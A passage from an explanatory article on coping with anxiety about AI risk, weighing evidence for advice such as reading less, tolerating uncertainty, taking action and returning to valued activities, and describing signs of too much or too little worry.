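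*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found only a weak connection between how often Czech students followed news of the war and how much they feared a nuclear one, and some of that connection may exist because frightened people look for more news. The advice to read less about AI rests mainly on clinical opinion. Trying it has little downside, though, because a sensible estimate rarely changes from day to day. Someone who has written down which events would double or halve their estimate could check for them once a month.

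Matthews's husband Justin, who is also a therapist, distinguishes between reading about AI out of curiosity and reading about it out of fear. Someone who wants information can stop when they have it, but someone who wants reassurance feels better for an hour and then has to ask again. Chatbots make this easy because they answer every time, though a person who asks one every night how likely extinction is will rarely learn anything after the first night. Clinicians writing in The New York Times say that long conversations with chatbots can lead to reassurance-seeking and rumination that people find hard to notice in themselves.

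Trials give this advice more support, although they usually test a whole course of treatment and not just cutting down on reassurance. Psychologists call the tendency to find not knowing unbearable "intolerance of uncertainty". In randomised trials, treatments that target it have reduced worry in people with generalised anxiety disorder. Patients practise leaving a question unanswered and discover that they can cope. This approach seems well suited to worry about AI, since nobody knows whether humanity will survive.

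Therapists also advise people to act on what they can influence. The mother in New Hampshire now uses an app to contact her elected representatives and ask for stronger rules on AI. Transcend's *Making a Difference Makes You Happy* describes findings that activists feel more satisfied with life and more connected to others, though happier people may also be more likely to become activists. *Heightened climate change concerns in adolescents linked to lower life satisfaction* (Hedrih, 2023) describes a study in which teenagers who worried more about the climate did more for the environment but were also less happy. Action is worth taking if it might reduce the danger, but it can't be relied on to cure anxiety, and feeling that one must never stop is another form of worry.

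The last common piece of advice is to return to activities that matter to you. Infobae's therapists suggest walking outdoors, seeing friends, making things or tidying a drawer. The Week cites Psychology Today's suggestion that therapists help clients distinguish between goals and values. A programmer's goal of leading a team may become impossible if AI takes over the work, but if she valued solving hard problems with other people, she can look for that elsewhere. Trials support planning rewarding activities as a treatment for depression, but using it to treat fear of AI is again a matter of clinical judgement.

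Some of the advice fits job worries better than fear of extinction. Thriveworks tells readers to challenge "catastrophic thoughts", such as predictions stated as facts. That helps someone who says "AI will kill us all by 2030" but whose own estimate is 5%. It is less useful for someone who already says "5%", because that number is itself the probability of a catastrophe. *Scoping review: climate change-related anxiety and worry* similarly notes that people with depression or generalised anxiety usually have an unrealistically bleak view of the future, but that fearing a real threat isn't necessarily inappropriate or harmful. A therapist can therefore help a client to sleep and work again without first persuading them that the risk is tiny.

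### Signs of too much worry

Whether someone needs help depends much more on how the worry affects their life than on how high their estimate is. The main signs are losing sleep night after night, checking the news or forecasts compulsively, withdrawing from friends and family, and being unable to work or study. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* notes that climate anxiety is not a mental disorder in itself but can become clinically significant when the emotions are difficult to control. The same presumably applies to anxiety about AI.

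Suppose a woman puts the risk of extinction at 3%. She reads about AI until three in the morning, has stopped answering her friends' messages and keeps missing deadlines. She should see a doctor or therapist, even though her estimate is lower than many experts'. A colleague who sleeps well and enjoys his weekends doesn't need treatment just because he puts the risk at 50%.

Doctors usually diagnose generalised anxiety disorder only after about six months of worry on most days, but people can ask for help sooner. Anyone who is thinking about suicide needs help immediately, from a crisis line or the emergency services. For moments of panic, Jenny Matthews suggests naming five things you can see, four you can feel, three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste. This may calm someone for a few minutes, but it doesn't treat the underlying problem. A doctor should check any new chest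 pain or trouble breathing.

### Signs of too little

People can also accept an estimate without letting it affect their decisions. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* found that as young Americans became more aware of the danger, they tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war wasn't imminent rather than become fatalistic. Someone who agrees that AI might kill everyone can make a similar retreat by always placing the danger some years further off.

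Suppose a man tells his friends there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2036. He has never looked at what any candidate says about AI, and he accepts a well-paid job at an AI company without asking whether his work would make its models safer or more dangerous. If he changed his estimate to one in a million, he would do nothing differently. He may be calm only because he has never thought about what his estimate implies.

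A man who gives a small probability of extinction but hasn't thought about what it means for his life can be hard to tell apart from someone who has. A nurse who shares his estimate might save slightly less, vote with AI in mind, give a little money to a cause she trusts, and otherwise live as she did before. One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would do differently if they learned that the risk was zero. The nurse could name these few changes, while the man could name none, and to call that reasonable he would have to show that his vote and his choice of job don't matter.

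Fiske thought people stayed inactive largely because they saw nothing useful to do, and she recommended that any frightening message include an action that ordinary people can take and that might work. A suggested action would help the man more than another alarming article would. It might also help someone with both problems, who reads about extinction for three hours a night but has never written to a politician about it.
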